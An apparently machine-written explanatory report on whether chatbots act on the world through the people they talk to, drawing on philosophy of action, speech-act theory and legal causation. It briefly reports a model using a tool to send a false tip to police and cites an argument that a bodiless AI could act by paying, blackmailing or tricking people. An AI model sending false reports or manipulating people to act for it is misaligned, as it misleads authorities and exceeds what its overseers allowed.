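# Whether chatbots act on the physical world through the people they talk to

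## From a chatbot's text to a physical change

A chatbot is a computer program that exchanges written messages with a person in ordinary language. It uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. People ask chatbots for recipes, help with letters, and advice about their health, money and work. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

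A chatbot that only exchanges messages cannot move anything itself, but after a conversation some of its users sign a petition, change their medical treatment, spend money or come to harm. People disagree about whether the chatbot has then acted on the physical world or only its users have. The disagreement matters in practice because a system that "only talks" tends to look safer than one that runs machinery.

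### How a language model produces a reply

A language model predicts how a text will continue. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". "Right", "around" and "back" are all plausible, and the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The software adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text. Each round adds one token, which is a word or piece of a word, so a reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of rounds.

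The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this training with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives "Mary" and guesses the next word. The training program compares the guess with the real next word, "had", and adjusts the weights to make "had" more likely. Then the model receives "Mary had", and the process continues through billions of words. A model with only this training will continue a text but will not reliably follow an instruction, so developers train it further. One common method rewards the replies that people prefer.

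A chatbot selects each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Someone who asks whether to take a job might get a reply that leans towards yes on Monday and a more cautious one on Tuesday.

### Chat, tools and robots

Developers can build very different products around the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that a developer builds around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. If a product offers only a chat interface, the model exchanges messages with a person and operates no other software or machine, so what happens next depends on what that person does.

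With tool use, some of the model's output goes to software instead. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the developer supplies a list of operations, such as "send email", and the format for requesting each one. When the model's output contains a request, the developer's program extracts the details (the address, the message), runs the operation and returns the result to the model. The model may then make more requests before producing a final answer. The program can therefore send an email without a person carrying out that step, whereas a model without the tool could only write the email or describe sending it.

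Some products make it harder to distinguish a chatbot that acts through a person from one that acts directly. OpenAI now sells agents called dots, which browse websites on a remote computer and can pay for purchases, though Mediasat notes that the user confirms every payment. Clicking "confirm" is also a person's choice, even if it takes little deliberation. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a computer to operate, it announced in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that ChatGPT "now thinks and acts", which suggests that it had not counted ordinary chat as acting.

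A robot can run on text, so producing text does not by itself distinguish a chatbot from a robot. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, took models that answered questions about images and trained them to control a robot arm in the same way, by producing tokens. They divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps and assigned a token to each step. A command to the arm was a string of eight numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation, one for the gripper and one to signal the end of the task. For one of the two models, they reused the 256 tokens that it used least. The largest version produced one to three commands a second, and the arm moved accordingly. The robot models described in *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) also produce a list of numbers at each step, such as the speeds of the joints, and some still do so by predicting tokens.

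So the difference between a chatbot and a system that plainly moves things is what receives the output, not that the chatbot only produces text. A robot arm executes the string it gets and a mail program sends the message, but a person who reads a chatbot's reply may do nothing.

### The chain from reply to deed

In an invented case, Nora keeps the accounts for a warehouse in Leeds, and a firm in Bristol, some two hundred miles away, has offered her a better job. She asks a chatbot whether to take it. The chatbot compares the salaries and rents she typed in, mentions her mother, who lives near Leeds, and recommends that she accept. Three months later Nora lives in Bristol.

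Several steps lie between the chatbot's reply and Nora's move, and any of them can fail. The text has to appear, and Nora has to read it, which she may do carelessly, skipping to the last line. Reading it has to change what she believes or intends. She may come to believe that the Bristol salary is still the better one after rent, but many people hold such a belief without ever forming the intention to move. If she does form it, she still has to sign the contract, give notice on her flat and hire the van. Other events can interfere at this stage, since a landlord may turn her down or her mother may fall ill. The physical change at issue, the relocation of Nora and her forty boxes to a different city, happens only after she has acted.

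Effects tend to shrink between a chatbot's text and a physical change. Suppose that conversations like Nora's lead ten more people in every hundred to intend to move, and that five of those ten do move. Researchers who ask about intentions will then find an effect twice as large as researchers who count moves. So it matters whether an experiment on chatbots measured attitudes (what people say they think or support) or behaviour (what researchers record them doing).

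The effects of a chatbot's text may also feed back into the chatbot. Nora may return to the chat and describe her new flat. OpenAI may then use that conversation to train a later model, since it lists information from users among its sources, though users can opt out. In the Donders Institute's *But aren't the Chatbots already embodied?*, Siddharth Chaturvedi describes a loop in which a reply influences a person, the person's action changes the world, and the change eventually appears in the data for the next generation of models. Chaturvedi calls this "proxy embodiment", with users serving as the chatbot's sensors and limbs. The earlier steps, including Nora's move to Bristol, do not depend on how much of this feedback occurs.

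Hers is one of several routes. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) lists four: people put a model's text on web pages, users ask for plans and carry them out, other software takes the text as input, and readers pick up ideas that change how they think about a subject. Nobody has to intend the outcome. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online companion to their book on the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mention a language model whose output brought hundreds of people to a nonexistent Halloween parade.

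In this report, a mediated effect is a physical change that a text causes only because someone who read it chose to do something. Nora's move and the crowd at the missing parade are both mediated effects. An email that a tool sends is not, at least until somebody opens it.

### Three questions in one

People who argue about whether the chatbot acted on the physical world when Nora moved often have different questions in mind. Some are asking whether the text has physical effects, and others whether producing the text is an action. Others are asking whether a court, or a company assessing the risks of its product, should treat an effect that depends on a person's choice in the same way as a direct one.

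The chatbot's text has physical effects, and explaining them requires nothing immaterial. The chatbot produces its reply through electrical changes in chips, which draw power and give off heat. The screen emits light, the light reaches Nora's eyes, and reading changes her brain. If she remembers the recommendation the next morning, her brain is physically different from what it would otherwise have been.

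A printed book also passes this test. A press puts ink on paper, the page reflects light, and the reader's brain changes. People have left home, changed religion and taken up arms after reading books. A road sign passes too, and so does a letter from an aunt recommending that Nora move to Bristol. If having physical effects were enough for acting on the world, every legible object would be acting on it all the time, and the claim that chatbots do so would be uninteresting.

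A more careful version of the point has the same difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues adopt a distinction between having a tangible body and being physically situated, which means interacting physically with some part of the universe. They argue that language models are situated even though they lack a body. That seems right, but a paperback is also situated, so being situated isn't enough to make a model's output an action. To support treating it as one, they also compare models with living things, which act and then perceive the results.

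The chatbot's reply answers Nora in particular, uses the figures she supplied and did not exist until she asked, whereas a book has an author who chose its words, and they are the same for every reader. These differences in how the text is produced and how closely it fits the reader might bear on whether producing it is an action, or on how strongly it influences a choice. They don't affect whether ink or pixels have physical effects, so the disagreement must be about the other two questions.

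These two questions can also have different answers. Philosophers disagree about what an action requires, and some accounts would imply that a chatbot cannot act. Even if those accounts are right, the company behind the chatbot might still bear some responsibility for Nora's move. A road sign performs no actions, but if it points drivers the wrong way down a one-way street, the authority that put it up may have to answer for a resulting crash. Someone could also accept that the chatbot acts when it produces a recommendation and still say that the move is Nora's, because she weighed the advice and could have ignored it. Most people would say the same if the advice had come from her aunt.

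Yudkowsky and Soares argue, on the other side, that a system without limbs could still get things done by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people, and they compare it to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. The comparison has force, since hardly anyone thinks such a boss is harmless because other people carry out his orders. But a crime boss has a plan and followers who expect to obey, whereas Nora's chatbot gave an opinion when she asked for one. Whether her choice makes a difference may depend on the kind of influence that came before it, and the fact that a person stood in between does not settle the question.

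### What it means for a conversation to cause a deed

So far Nora's story has taken for granted that the conversation made a difference. It may not have. She had a better offer, and she might have gone anyway. A claim about cause needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and for a deed that a person either does or does not do, the comparison is a subtraction:

P(deed | conversation given) − P(deed | conversation withheld)

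P stands for probability. "Given" and "withheld" refer to an intervention in which somebody provides the conversation or holds it back, regardless of who would have sought it out. Researchers cannot do the subtraction for Nora alone, because she either had the conversation or did not, and they cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. They can estimate the average effect for a group by randomly choosing who receives a conversation and comparing the average outcomes of those who do and those who do not.

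Comparing people who choose to use a chatbot with people who don't can suggest an influence that doesn't exist. In an invented example, 1,000 people have job offers in another city, and the chatbot has no effect on whether they move. Of the 400 who are keen to go, 60% will move, as will 10% of the 600 who are lukewarm. Keen people like to talk about their plans, so 300 of them consult the chatbot, compared with 100 of the lukewarm. Among the 400 who consulted it, 190 move (47.5%), compared with 110 of the 600 who did not (about 18%). The gap of 29 percentage points arises only because keen people were more likely both to consult the chatbot and to move.

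Random assignment removes this error. If a coin toss decides who gets the conversation, keenness can't affect who ends up in which group. Each group of 500 will contain about 200 keen people and 300 lukewarm ones, and about 150 people in each group will move, so the difference is close to zero, as it should be. The great advantage of random assignment over correcting for differences afterwards is that it also balances those nobody thought to measure, such as savings or a dislike of the boss.

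If the conversation has some influence, 175 of the 500 people who received it might move, compared with 150 of the 500 in the other group. The estimated effect is then five percentage points (35% against 30%). With groups this small, luck in the coin tosses could account for the difference, since the 95% interval runs from about minus one point to plus eleven. With 5,000 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval of roughly three to seven points. Experiments on modest effects therefore need many participants.

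An average also doesn't show whose decisions changed. The conversation might have produced the 25 additional movers by persuading 25 people to go, or equally by persuading 60 to go and 35 to stay. The figure also depends on what the other group received. A conversation may have a large effect compared with nothing but a small one compared with a good leaflet or a talk with a friend, so any report of an effect should state the comparison.

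The subtraction works the same way for a drug, a road sign or an agent that signs the lease itself. It measures how much difference something makes, but not how it makes that difference or whether anyone's choice was involved. So even a perfect experiment would not settle how responsible to hold a chatbot's maker for Nora's move.

Even modest effects deserve attention when a chatbot has many users. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users asked about a move like Nora's in a year, or 1.2 million people, and the chatbot's answers raised the share who moved by an average of five percentage points, there would be 60,000 more moves. No experiment could identify which of the movers would otherwise not have moved.

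## Whether producing text counts as acting

An experiment could show that conversations with a chatbot make people move house but still leave open whether the chatbot did anything. People say that a volcano destroyed a village or that detergent removes stains, but nobody considers either an agent. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, attributes such examples to sceptics, who regard talk of AI "doing" things as a manner of speaking. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the field's standard textbook, treat AI systems as agents from the start, and Wong complains that they never defend the premise.

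Wong separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a system does something or it merely happens to the system. For example, a woman may raise her hand in greeting, or a magnetic pulse to her brain may make it rise. The second is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have written mostly about the first question because their examples were healthy adults, and nobody doubts that they can act. Whether a chatbot can act is in doubt, so theories made for people are hard to apply to chatbots.

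### A language model's actuator

An actuator is the part a system uses to change its surroundings, such as a hand or a motor. A language model in a chat interface seems to have none, and some researchers consider this a basic difference between language models and living things. Kulveit and colleagues think the difference is one of degree. They argue that the model's output functions as an actuator and reaches the world by the four routes already described, from web pages to changes in how readers think. They call each token in a conversation a "micro-action" and say that together these influence the world.

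Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on active inference, a theory of how brains and other living systems work. In this theory, an organism constantly predicts what its senses will deliver and keeps the gap between prediction and input small. Someone who expects a warm room and finds it cold can close the gap by revising the expectation, which is perception, or by lighting the stove, which is action. The theory also draws a boundary around the organism, made up of sensory states, through which the surroundings influence the organism, and action states, through which the organism influences its surroundings. Kulveit and colleagues treat the text a language model takes in as sensory states and the text it produces as action states.

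Text output can reasonably be classed as action, but that classification proves less than the word "action" suggests, since a thermostat's output also changes the room. The person lights the stove to make the room match the expectation, whereas a chatbot adds a token because that token is likely to follow the earlier ones. Kulveit and colleagues say that language models mostly do not perceive the results of their output, but that is a separate question from whether the output is an action.

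The extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot gives better grounds for calling its output goal-directed. Developers reward the replies that people prefer, and after enough of this the chatbot tends to produce replies that users would rate well, on subjects as different as rent and Roman history. If Nora rephrases her question or changes the salary, the reply changes but still tends towards one she would rate well. A paperback does not adjust to its reader in this way. The chatbot's output is therefore goal-directed in an undemanding sense, which does not require the chatbot to want anything.

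One objection is that a chatbot cannot act because it has no body. Kulveit and colleagues borrow a distinction from a researcher named McGregor, between having a tangible body and being physically situated, that answers one version of this objection. A robot vacuum cleaner has a tangible body that its owner can pick up, whereas Nora could not point to the thing that answered her. But a running model is still physically situated, unlike the number seven or a chess opening considered purely as a sequence of moves. Someone who argues that a chatbot cannot act because it is "just information" mistakenly treats it like the chess opening. Pointing out this mistake answers that argument, but it does not show that the chatbot's output is an action.

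In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) go further and deny that choosing an action in physical space differs in principle from choosing one in a more abstract space such as language. The robot arms that run on tokens illustrate this. But Beaulieu and Kriegman don't think that having a body or moving it is enough for embodiment. They think an embodied system must continually help determine what its body does, how it is built and whether it holds together. They argue that, under the right conditions, a program that cannot move through space might be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. An ordinary chat about a job in Bristol hardly meets those conditions, because nothing in it affects whether the servers keep running.

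Another argument that producing text counts as acting comes from the theory that thinking consists in drawing conclusions from representations of the world. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) present this theory fairly in *Transforming Agency*, but reject it. A person who reads a forecast of rain and knows what umbrellas are for takes one. A language model can draw the same conclusion from the same forecast, and although it cannot carry the umbrella, it can tell the person to take it or signal a car to close its window. If the reasoning is what matters, it makes little difference whether the result is carried out through a hand, a message or a motor. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that an output is not an action just because a system produced it. For example, being blown towards a bicycle by the wind is not an action, even if the rider's hand ends up where it would have if they had reached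 for it.

### Davidson's queen

The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), uses three ways of spilling coffee to distinguish actions from mere happenings. A man may spill it intentionally, he may empty his cup on purpose believing that it holds tea, or he may spill it because somebody jiggles his hand. Davidson counts the first two spills as the man's actions, but not the third. In the second case, the man did not intend to spill coffee, but he did intend to empty his cup, and emptying the cup and spilling the coffee were the same act. Davidson concludes that someone is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under at least one description.

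Davidson then asks how a person's deeds can reach so far. In his example, a queen moves her hand, pouring poison into the king's ear, and the king dies. Davidson counts the movement, the pouring and the killing as one action. Once the queen has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, and "she killed the king" describes that same movement by one of its results. "We never do more than move our bodies," he writes, "the rest is up to nature." The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this feature of how we describe actions the accordion effect, because the description can stretch to include more and more consequences. In Davidson's version, the action is still only the bodily movement, however many consequences the description includes.

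If producing a reply is an action, the distance between a data centre and a flat in Bristol is no reason to deny that later events are the chatbot's doing. The king's death was also some distance from the queen's hand, and it was still her doing. Davidson is more cautious when a second person acts in between. He notes that if Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, we won't say that Jones shot Clifford, and we may or may not say that Jones killed him.

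Causing an effect isn't enough to make something an agent. When Jones swings a bat and the ball breaks a window, Jones broke the window, but we don't say that the bat did, although its movement was among the causes. According to Davidson, the accordion effect, which lets us describe what someone did by its consequences, applies only to agents. So a list of the effects of a chatbot's text, however long, can't establish that the chatbot acts. This is a serious problem for the argument from the four routes, which infers from the effects of the output that the output is an action.

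Davidson would count the chatbot's output as an action only if it was intentional under some description, most likely "answering Nora's question". He holds that beliefs and desires are among the causes of an intentional action, and the two sides dispute whether a language model has any. Under a test that Wong takes from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, the agent must be able to say, from her own point of view, why she did what she did. A chatbot passes this test easily, perhaps too easily. If asked why it recommended Bristol, it will mention the salary and the rent, but it composes that explanation in the same way as any other text and would probably produce something equally fluent if the salary had played no part. People also make up reasons afterwards, but there is little doubt that they sometimes act for the reasons they give.

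Davidson describes action in terms of bodily movement, but he stretches that term to cover standing still and mental acts such as deciding and computing, so his account doesn't immediately rule out chatbots. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, wants to drop the body from the account altogether and suggests that trying is all we ever do. A patient with a paralysed arm tries to move it and fails, because the arm is as much a part of nature as a weight too heavy to lift. A passage on action in Leiter Reports (2011), a philosophy blog, instead defines acting as exercising a power to move one's body, though it says actions such as skiing or hammering extend beyond the skin to include the skis or the hammer. On that view, a language model can't begin an action because it has no body to move.

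The lack of a body seems a weak reason to deny that a chatbot acts when it produces text. A paralysed woman who writes and sends an email through a brain implant has acted, even though her fingers didn't move. If a chatbot doesn't act, the reason is that nothing in it tries or intends to do anything.

### Causing and doing

Someone might still argue that the chatbot caused Nora's move without doing anything. A distinction from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré could support this. In their view, the basic cases of responsibility are ones we describe without mentioning causes, such as "he pushed it" and "he broke it." We say "he caused a fire" by analogy with these cases, when only normal conditions lie between what the person did and the result.

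In *Causing Things and Doing Things*, Steward (2014) argues that there is no separate class of simple doings that don't involve causing something. Even pushing a door is causing something, and an action is an agent's causing of a result. She also denies that an action must be an event inside the agent that starts the rest. In her example of a printer, the carriage moves and ink passes to the paper, but the whole printer does the printing, and people can see it print without seeing the parts at work.

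By the same reasoning, a chatbot can produce a recommendation as a whole system, and it would be wrong to object that only some chips switched on and off. This shows that the chatbot causes something, but not that it acts. Steward claims that all acting is causing, and it does not follow that all causing is acting. If it did, printers would be agents in the sense that matters here. The whole system is also harder to identify for a chatbot than for a printer, which is a single physical object. For ChatGPT, the candidates include the weights, the single conversation, the hardware and the product that OpenAI sells.

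### The bacterium's three advantages

Barandiaran and Almendros start from an idea that many definitions of agency share: "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". They use a 2009 account by Barandiaran and others that turns this idea into three conditions. Their model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

The condition of individuality requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. The bacterium meets this condition because its metabolism makes its parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. A chat assistant doesn't, because engineers build and maintain it, and the advice it gives Nora does nothing to keep it in existence. Good advice may keep her subscribing, and subscriptions pay for servers, but the company is then sustaining the assistant. Barandiaran and Almendros allow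 that self-production can happen above the level of metabolism. A person is also a network of habits sustained by use, and someone can become a writer by writing every morning. A conversation leaves no such trace in a language model, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

Normativity means that things can go well or badly for the system by its own standards. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what the bacterium is, and it will die if it gets too much wrong. The standards that shape a chatbot come from a training procedure that people designed, so if Nora hates Bristol, nothing has gone wrong for the chatbot. Barandiaran and Almendros cite as further evidence that language models never notice their own mistakes unless someone prompts them to look. This evidence is out of date, since models that write out their reasoning before answering often correct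 a step unasked. But these models still don't meet the normativity condition, because they have nothing at stake in whether their arithmetic is right.

Interactional asymmetry requires a system to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A swimming bacterium meets this condition. A patient whom a nurse turns over in bed does not, even though the patient ends up in a better position, because the turning was the nurse's action. A chat assistant waits for a prompt, and the prompt and the weights then determine its reply, apart from chance. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this process to rolling downhill. They concede that a model with memory, planning and tools partly meets the condition, because each token becomes part of the input for the next and the model can therefore reshape the slope as it goes.

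They conclude that a chatbot carries out operations, which outsiders can describe by the purpose they serve, and that only agents perform actions. They suggest the neutral word "task" for work that can be either, such as calculating or holding a conversation. Advising Nora is a task, which her aunt performs as an action and the chatbot as an operation.

This argument is careful, but it rules out much more than chatbots. An industrial robot doesn't build itself or set its own standards either, so it fails on individuality and normativity just as a chatbot does. The argument therefore doesn't support the claim that robots act on the physical world and chatbots don't. Borrowed goals raise another worry, because a soldier who digs a trench under orders acts even though the trench serves someone else's purpose. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that obeying matters to the soldier as part of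 the soldier's own life. That answer seems fair, but it shows how much their argument depends on having a life.

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, object to drawing a single line between agents and everything else. They think agency comes in degrees and along several dimensions, and that philosophers who hold every candidate to the standard of an adult human miss what matters about chatbots, which is that they respond to social norms and can alter relationships and institutions. One of their examples is CarynAI, a chatbot version of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, which had about 1,000 customers in May 2023 at a dollar a minute. Knowing whether CarynAI passes a threshold for agency tells us little about how it will affect its customers' other relationships. The partial pass on interactional asymmetry also fits a view of agency as a matter of degree better than a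 single threshold.

The two camps agree more on practical matters than they seem to. Barandiaran and Almendros criticise writers who suppose that language models would pose less risk if everyone accepted that the models are stupid machines. They think a system can lack agency and still transform the agency of the people who use it.

### Words without a speaker

A chatbot's output is language, and people can act by using language. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin distinguished three acts in a single utterance. Suppose that Nora's aunt tells her, "Take the job." The aunt performs a locutionary act by producing those words with their meaning. She also advises Nora, which is an illocutionary act and depends on conventions. Her words may then persuade Nora or annoy her. Bringing about such an effect in the listener is a perlocutionary act. The aunt can say "I hereby advise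 you to take the job", but "I hereby persuade you" is absurd, because whether Nora is persuaded is up to Nora.

Readers understand a chatbot's words, and its text has perlocutionary effects, meaning that it influences what they think, feel or do. The dispute is about whether a chatbot can perform illocutionary acts, such as advising, asserting or promising.

Philosophers who doubt that producing text counts as acting usually point to what speakers owe their listeners. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr 2025), a man who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays is responsible to her for the truth of that claim and for having some reason to believe it. If she finds the doors locked, she in particular can complain. A promise to mow her lawn creates the same kind of obligation, to her and nobody else. Several of the writers Löhr discusses hold that no computer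 can have such obligations. René van Woudenberg and two colleagues deny that ChatGPT can assert anything, because asserting something means taking responsibility for its truth. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that only those for whom losing credibility would be bad can make assertions, and that nothing is good or bad for a system without interests.

In *Words Without Consequence*, an Atlantic essay quoted by MIT News, MIT professor Deb Roy similarly argues that the penalties and loss of reputation that keep human speech honest presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse" by what it says. A language model, Roy argues, has no such future. *Large Models of What?* (2024) also finds that what language models do differs from what people do in conversation in ways that undermine literal comparisons between the two.

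This definition of speech is too strict. A dying man who reveals where he hid the money has certainly told somebody something, even though he won't live to face the consequences. Roy could reply that the practice of telling people things exists only because most speakers do have something to lose, and that a chatbot relies on the trust they have built up. That seems right, and it explains why readers' trust in a chatbot's text is worrying, since that trust developed around people who could be held accountable.

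One popular view is that a company speaks through its chatbot, as it would through a form letter, and so takes on a speaker's obligations. Löhr accepts this for simple cases. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he also imagines a later assistant that keeps learning in the customer's home, promises to turn on the oven at six, and doesn't do it. Löhr thinks Amazon has broken no promise here, because it neither chose the assistant's words nor could have predicted them, and the device isn't defective, since anything that learns makes mistakes. Then either nobody promised anything, and we have no words for what the assistant did, or we must widen the idea of responsibility to cover the assistant, which is the option Löhr prefers.

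Löhr's example of an imaginary Amazon oven depends heavily on the oven's learning. A company that trains one model, fixes its weights and serves it to millions of people has far more control over how the model tends to answer than Amazon has over the oven. The company can't foresee each sentence the model will produce, but employers can't foresee everything their staff will say either. The gap Löhr describes may therefore be narrower for the chatbots people use today than in his example.

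Even if sceptics are right that producing text isn't a speech act for a chatbot, the text has the same perlocutionary effects, meaning effects on the reader. A person can be persuaded by text that nobody asserted, just as people can be made to leave a building by a fire alarm, which makes no assertion.

### Four cases

In 2024 hundreds of people came to the centre of Dublin for a Halloween parade that AI-written web pages had announced but nobody had planned. The model used no tools. It produced text, the people behind a website published it, and readers chose to go. Nothing suggests that any person or AI system meant to gather a crowd.

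In an example of Davidson's, an officer presses a button to call for tea and instead fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. He sank the ship, though unintentionally, because he pressed the button on purpose. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have been the agent. Similarly, if the model was intentionally writing an event listing, it gathered the crowd unintentionally. If it intended nothing, it was more like the officer thrown by the wave. Observing the crowd would not show which was the case. The announcement was hollow as a speech act because the event had no organiser, but it still brought people into the street.

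The AI Village is a public project in which several language models operate computers and pursue goals that people give them. Models there organised a public storytelling event, which people attended. This case involves tool use, because the models made arrangements online themselves. The attendance was still a mediated effect, as in Dublin. But it matched a goal that had guided many steps, and the models come much closer to being the source of what happened than a chatbot that waits for Nora's next message. They still fail the conditions of individuality and normativity. Their invitation to the event is also odd as a speech act, since an invitation usually commits the host to being there.

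In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model used a tool, so its output became a message to the police without passing through a person. Steward quotes the philosopher Sterling Lamprecht, who says that when he hears a knock at the door at night, he wants to know who or what is knocking, not the laws of acoustics. A detective who asks where the tip came from wants the same sort of answer, and "Claude Haiku 4.5" is a correct one. It is much harder to say whether the model lied, because lying requires an intention to deceive.

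The tip ended up among the spam and seems to have misled nobody. In Dublin, the model only wrote text, but a crowd came out into the streets. An output can therefore have a large physical effect even when that effect depends on hundreds of people's free choices, while a much more direct route may achieve little. A safety review that looked only at tool use would rank the tip above Dublin, although Dublin had the larger physical effect. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers a series of such incidents, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, without waiting for a theory of machine intention.

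Since October 2026, a state-approved pilot in Utah has let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

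A prescription is an institutional act, like a verdict or a marriage declaration. It changes what a pharmacist may hand over, whether or not it persuades anyone. For patient 100, the AI's text is a proposal that takes effect when the physician approves it, but for patient 101 the same words from the same program are the prescription. The difference is the standing Utah gives the output, since the model has not acquired an intention or a conscience between the two patients. From patient 101 on, the case counts as tool use because the order goes out without a person carrying out the step, although the patient still has to collect the cream and rub it in.

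The AI's prescription is a problem for the view that words do nothing without an accountable speaker, because it has official effect and its accountability comes from the rules, not the speaker. Treating the prescription as proof that the AI is an agent is equally problematic, because a legislature could give a vending machine the same standing.

### Thin and thick action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that some behaviour is action only "in some fairly weak sense". It contrasts this with much human action, in which a person weighs the options, adopts a goal and is aware of pursuing it. Most of the disagreement about chatbots is easier to follow with a similar distinction between a thin notion of action, which covers any goal-directed output that has effects, and a thick notion, which also requires intention, reasons and someone who can answer for the action.

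A chat assistant acts in the thin sense whenever it replies, because training has directed its replies towards an end and the replies affect people. So did the models in the AI Village and the one that wrote to the Philadelphia police. A system that acts in this sense can't be assumed harmless just because it has no limbs. Developers therefore have reason to test and restrict its text as they would a robot's movements, whether or not the system means what it writes.

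Chatbots can be praised or blamed only if they act in the thick sense, which requires intention. The same condition applies to claims that a chatbot lied to the police, promised to turn on the oven or owes Nora an apology. It also applies to Davidson's accordion effect, since the model can be said to have gathered the crowd in Dublin, and not merely to have produced text that was among the causes, only if it did something intentionally. Present evidence does not establish that it did. Chatbots behave as one would expect of a system with intentions, but also as one would expect of a system trained on the writings of people who had them, so further conversation with one is unlikely to settle the question.

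Claims about physical effects, average effects or a company's responsibility for its product can be made without either the thin or the thick notion of acting. Nora's chatbot acted in the thin sense when it recommended Bristol. Claiming that it moved her there would require the thick notion and an account of what her own decision contributed.

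## When the effect passes through another person's choice

The best reason to treat Nora's move differently from something the chatbot did directly is that she decided to move. Treating her like a mail program that sends whatever it receives would ignore that decision and excuse anyone who follows bad advice.

The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams defended the autonomy doctrine, which places responsibility for a result on the last person to make a free choice, together with any accomplices. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the English criminal courts, Williams claimed only that responsibility should not extend back past a free choice, and did not mean the doctrine as a scientific theory. He accepted that researchers can study human behaviour as the effect of causes, and that a judge may consider those causes when passing sentence.

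### Where Hart and Honoré stop tracing causes

Williams relied on Hart and Honoré, whose *Causation in the Law* was first published in 1959. They wanted to know how people choose which of the conditions needed for an event to call its cause. For example, a house fire needs oxygen as well as an arsonist, yet we say that the arsonist caused it. As Lipton (1992) reconstructs their answer in *Causation Outside the Law*, a cause is either a voluntary human act or something abnormal in the circumstances, provided that no later act or coincidence has replaced it as the cause.

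In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The flames are about to die out when B, who has nothing to do with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. There would have been no forest fire without the cigarette, but Hart and Honoré say that B caused it. B's act breaks the causal chain because it is free, deliberate and informed. In the passage that Steward discusses, they say that the analogy with "he did it" fails in such cases because the result no longer looks like an extension of what the first person did.

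According to MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, an act is not fully voluntary if the person lacked knowledge, acted under duress or had no fair choice.

Even if Nora passes all these tests, her case differs from B's because the chatbot gave her a reason to move, whereas B didn't pour the petrol on A's recommendation. Hart and Honoré treat giving someone a reason to act as a separate relation. If one person bribes, advises or persuades another, even a fully voluntary act may leave the causal chain unbroken, and we say that the first person "induced" or "procured" it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists a similar condition for an intervening act in Anglo-American law, which is that the later person must act independently of any motive the earlier one supplied. So even under the theory that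 gives the most weight to free choice, Nora's choosing freely doesn't necessarily break the chain between the chatbot and her move.

The legal philosopher John Gardner, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Causation in the Law*, suggests that people bear more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they merely give them an opportunity to do. In his example, a police officer investigating a burglary steals the householder's wallet. The burglar gave the officer an opportunity to steal it but no reason to, and is unlikely to be held responsible for the theft. A website that lists flats in Bristol similarly gives Nora an opportunity, while a recommendation also gives her a reason to act.

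How responsible someone is for influencing another person's choice depends on the kind of reason involved. A bribe creates a new reason, while good advice mostly points to reasons that already exist. If the chatbot shows Nora that the Bristol job pays better after rent, her reason for going is the pay, which comes from the Bristol firm. An adviser who gets the facts right therefore seems less responsible than someone who bribes or lies, although Hart and Honoré put advising and bribing in the same category.

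### Replies to the rule

Joel Feinberg, who named the accordion effect, rejected the autonomy doctrine's assumption that an act cannot be both its agent's own and somebody else's doing. *Novus Actus and Beyond* draws on his essay "Causing Voluntary Actions" (1966). Feinberg argued that people prompt one another's actions all the time, and that whose act it is depends on how much prompting was needed. If a casual remark was enough, the character of the person who acted explains most of what happened, and the act is mostly theirs. If it took a very strong push to make someone do what they would otherwise have resisted, the act also belongs to the person who pushed. Feinberg also held that the more expectable a response is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, even if it is voluntary.

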